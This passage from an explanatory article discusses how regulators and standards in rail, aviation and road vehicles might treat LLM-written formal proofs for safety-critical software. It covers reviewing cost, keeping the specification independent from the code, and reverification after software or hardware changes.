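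The rail industry is more receptive to formal proof. Its software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 succeeded in 2023, highly recommends formal proof at the two highest safety levels. Since 1998, the driverless trains of Paris Métro line 14 have run on software developed with proofs. Comparing independent translations is also familiar in rail. Mebsout and Tinelli credit the technique to tools from Prover Technology and Systerel, two companies that work on rail signalling. A signalling engineer with an AI-written proof would therefore have to defend the use of AI but not of proofs.

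### AI inside the product and AI used to develop it

Most new rules on AI concern machines that contain it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, such as a network that detects pedestrians. In aviation, SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing a standard for systems that use machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and supporting documents due in mid-2027.

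EASA is developing regulations in parallel. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave generative AI for later. In June 2026 EASA published a draft of its last planned concept paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which no human user may be present (EASA, 2026). The FAA issued its first AI roadmap in July 2024. Its two goals are "the safety of AI and the use of AI for safety", according to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

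A company that uses an LLM only to find proofs puts no machine learning into the aircraft, so a standard like ED-324 is largely irrelevant. The older rules about tools apply instead. EASA's conference paper explicitly applies those rules to AI, but it is a discussion paper and is not binding. The draft standard ISO 22440 may go further for road vehicles and industry. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a slide deck from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, mentions an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

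The American position is less explicit. *BWB and AI* (2026), a post by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, finds no FAA rule or circular on aircraft that AI has helped to design. The consultancy expects the agency to treat AI output as design data that must meet the existing requirements, regardless of its source. That would suit AI-written proofs well, since a proof checker applies the same test whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

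### Reviewing a proof nobody can read

A reviewer who read 100 lines an hour would need 65,000 hours, or nearly 40 working years, to read the 6.5 million lines of DeepMind's Signal proofs. The 26,000 lines that people have to trust would take 260 hours, about seven weeks. A certifier could reasonably insist that someone review those 26,000 lines, and accept a fresh run of the checker on the authority's own computers in place of reading the proofs.

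Seven weeks is probably too low an estimate for a first project, because errors in a description of a processor are hard to spot by reading. Once the authority had accepted that description, reviewers of later projects could concentrate on the requirements and assumptions for each aircraft. They would also need to know why each one is there. For example, a 0.14-second delay in a model is hard to judge without the brake test that revealed it.

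LLMs also give different answers from one run to the next. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason LLM-generated code is hard to inspect and maintain. This variation matters much less for proofs, because once the checker has accepted a proof, the company can store it and check it again decades later, even if the LLM that wrote it is no longer available.

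### When one AI writes both the design and the evidence

For the most critical software, DO-178C requires independence for many checks, meaning that someone other than the developer carries them out. A tool can take that person's place, so a proof checker can provide independence for the claim that the code meets its formula, but not for the formula itself.

Suppose the requirements document defines the distance to the obstacle from the front bumper, but the car's camera sits behind the windscreen, 1.5 metres further back. An AI agent overlooks the difference and uses the camera's distance in both the specification and the code. The code matches the specification, so the proof succeeds. If the car starts braking at 5 m/s² just in time to stop within the camera's distance, its bumper hits the obstacle at 3.9 m/s (14 km/h).

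If another team had written the specification from the same document and subtracted the 1.5 metres, the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake. The easiest way to preserve independence is therefore to prevent the agent that writes the code from also writing the specification, and to have people approve the specification before the proof search begins. DeepMind's process for Signal had that approval step. A second AI reviewer would help catch careless slips, but a certifier would need evidence about how often the two AIs make the same mistake.

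### After a change

Software changes throughout an aircraft's life. Under the FAA circular, a company that modifies approved software first analyses the effects of the change and then decides what to verify again. Proofs have already saved time at this stage. Dassault Aviation used formal analysis to check that abnormal inputs could not break the flight-control software of its Falcon jets, in programs of about 50,000 lines. According to Moy and Ledinot, an expert needed roughly a month to set the analysis up, about as long as the manual analysis it replaced. It therefore saved no time on the first release, but it saved about a month on each later one because engineers could rerun it themselves.

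Dassault's engineers needed the expert again only after substantial changes to the algorithms, when the extra conditions that guided the tools might no longer be right. Finding such conditions is much like finding invariants, which LLMs now do well. AI could make verification after a change routine for companies that have no such expert. These companies could also switch to a newer LLM whenever they liked, unless the LLM itself needed qualification. In that case, they would have to repeat the qualification for every new version, and new versions come out every few months.

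Successfully rerunning a proof doesn't show that the rest of the assurance case still holds. After the software change in Lützow and colleagues' brake experiment, for example, a proof based on the old ranges would still pass the checker, although the brake no longer stayed within them. The analysis of a change has to identify outdated measurements as well as outdated theorems, and new measurements take much longer than a new proof. Changing the brake pad supplier may require no new proof but still invalidate the evidence that 4 m/s² is a safe assumption.

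### No reported approval yet

Aircraft with formally verified software are in service, but at Airbus, people wrote the contracts and conventional tools found the proofs. None of the projects described so far reports that a regulator has accepted an AI-written proof as evidence for a safety-critical product. The infant incubator project by Tahat and colleagues comes closest in form. An OpenAI GPT-5.2 coding model, guided by the team's rules, turned requirements from an FAA handbook into more than 40 formal contracts. The team presents the work as a proof of concept and claims no approval.

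A company could follow the example of NASA's simulated qualification of Kind 2 and prepare a complete application for a small flight-control function. The application would include AI-written proofs, a qualified checker and specifications approved by people who did not work on the code. Certification staff would review it as if it were real, and their objections would show whether the existing rules for tools are enough. The exercise should include at least one change to the software and one to the hardware, so that the reviewers also see which evidence the company renews after each change.
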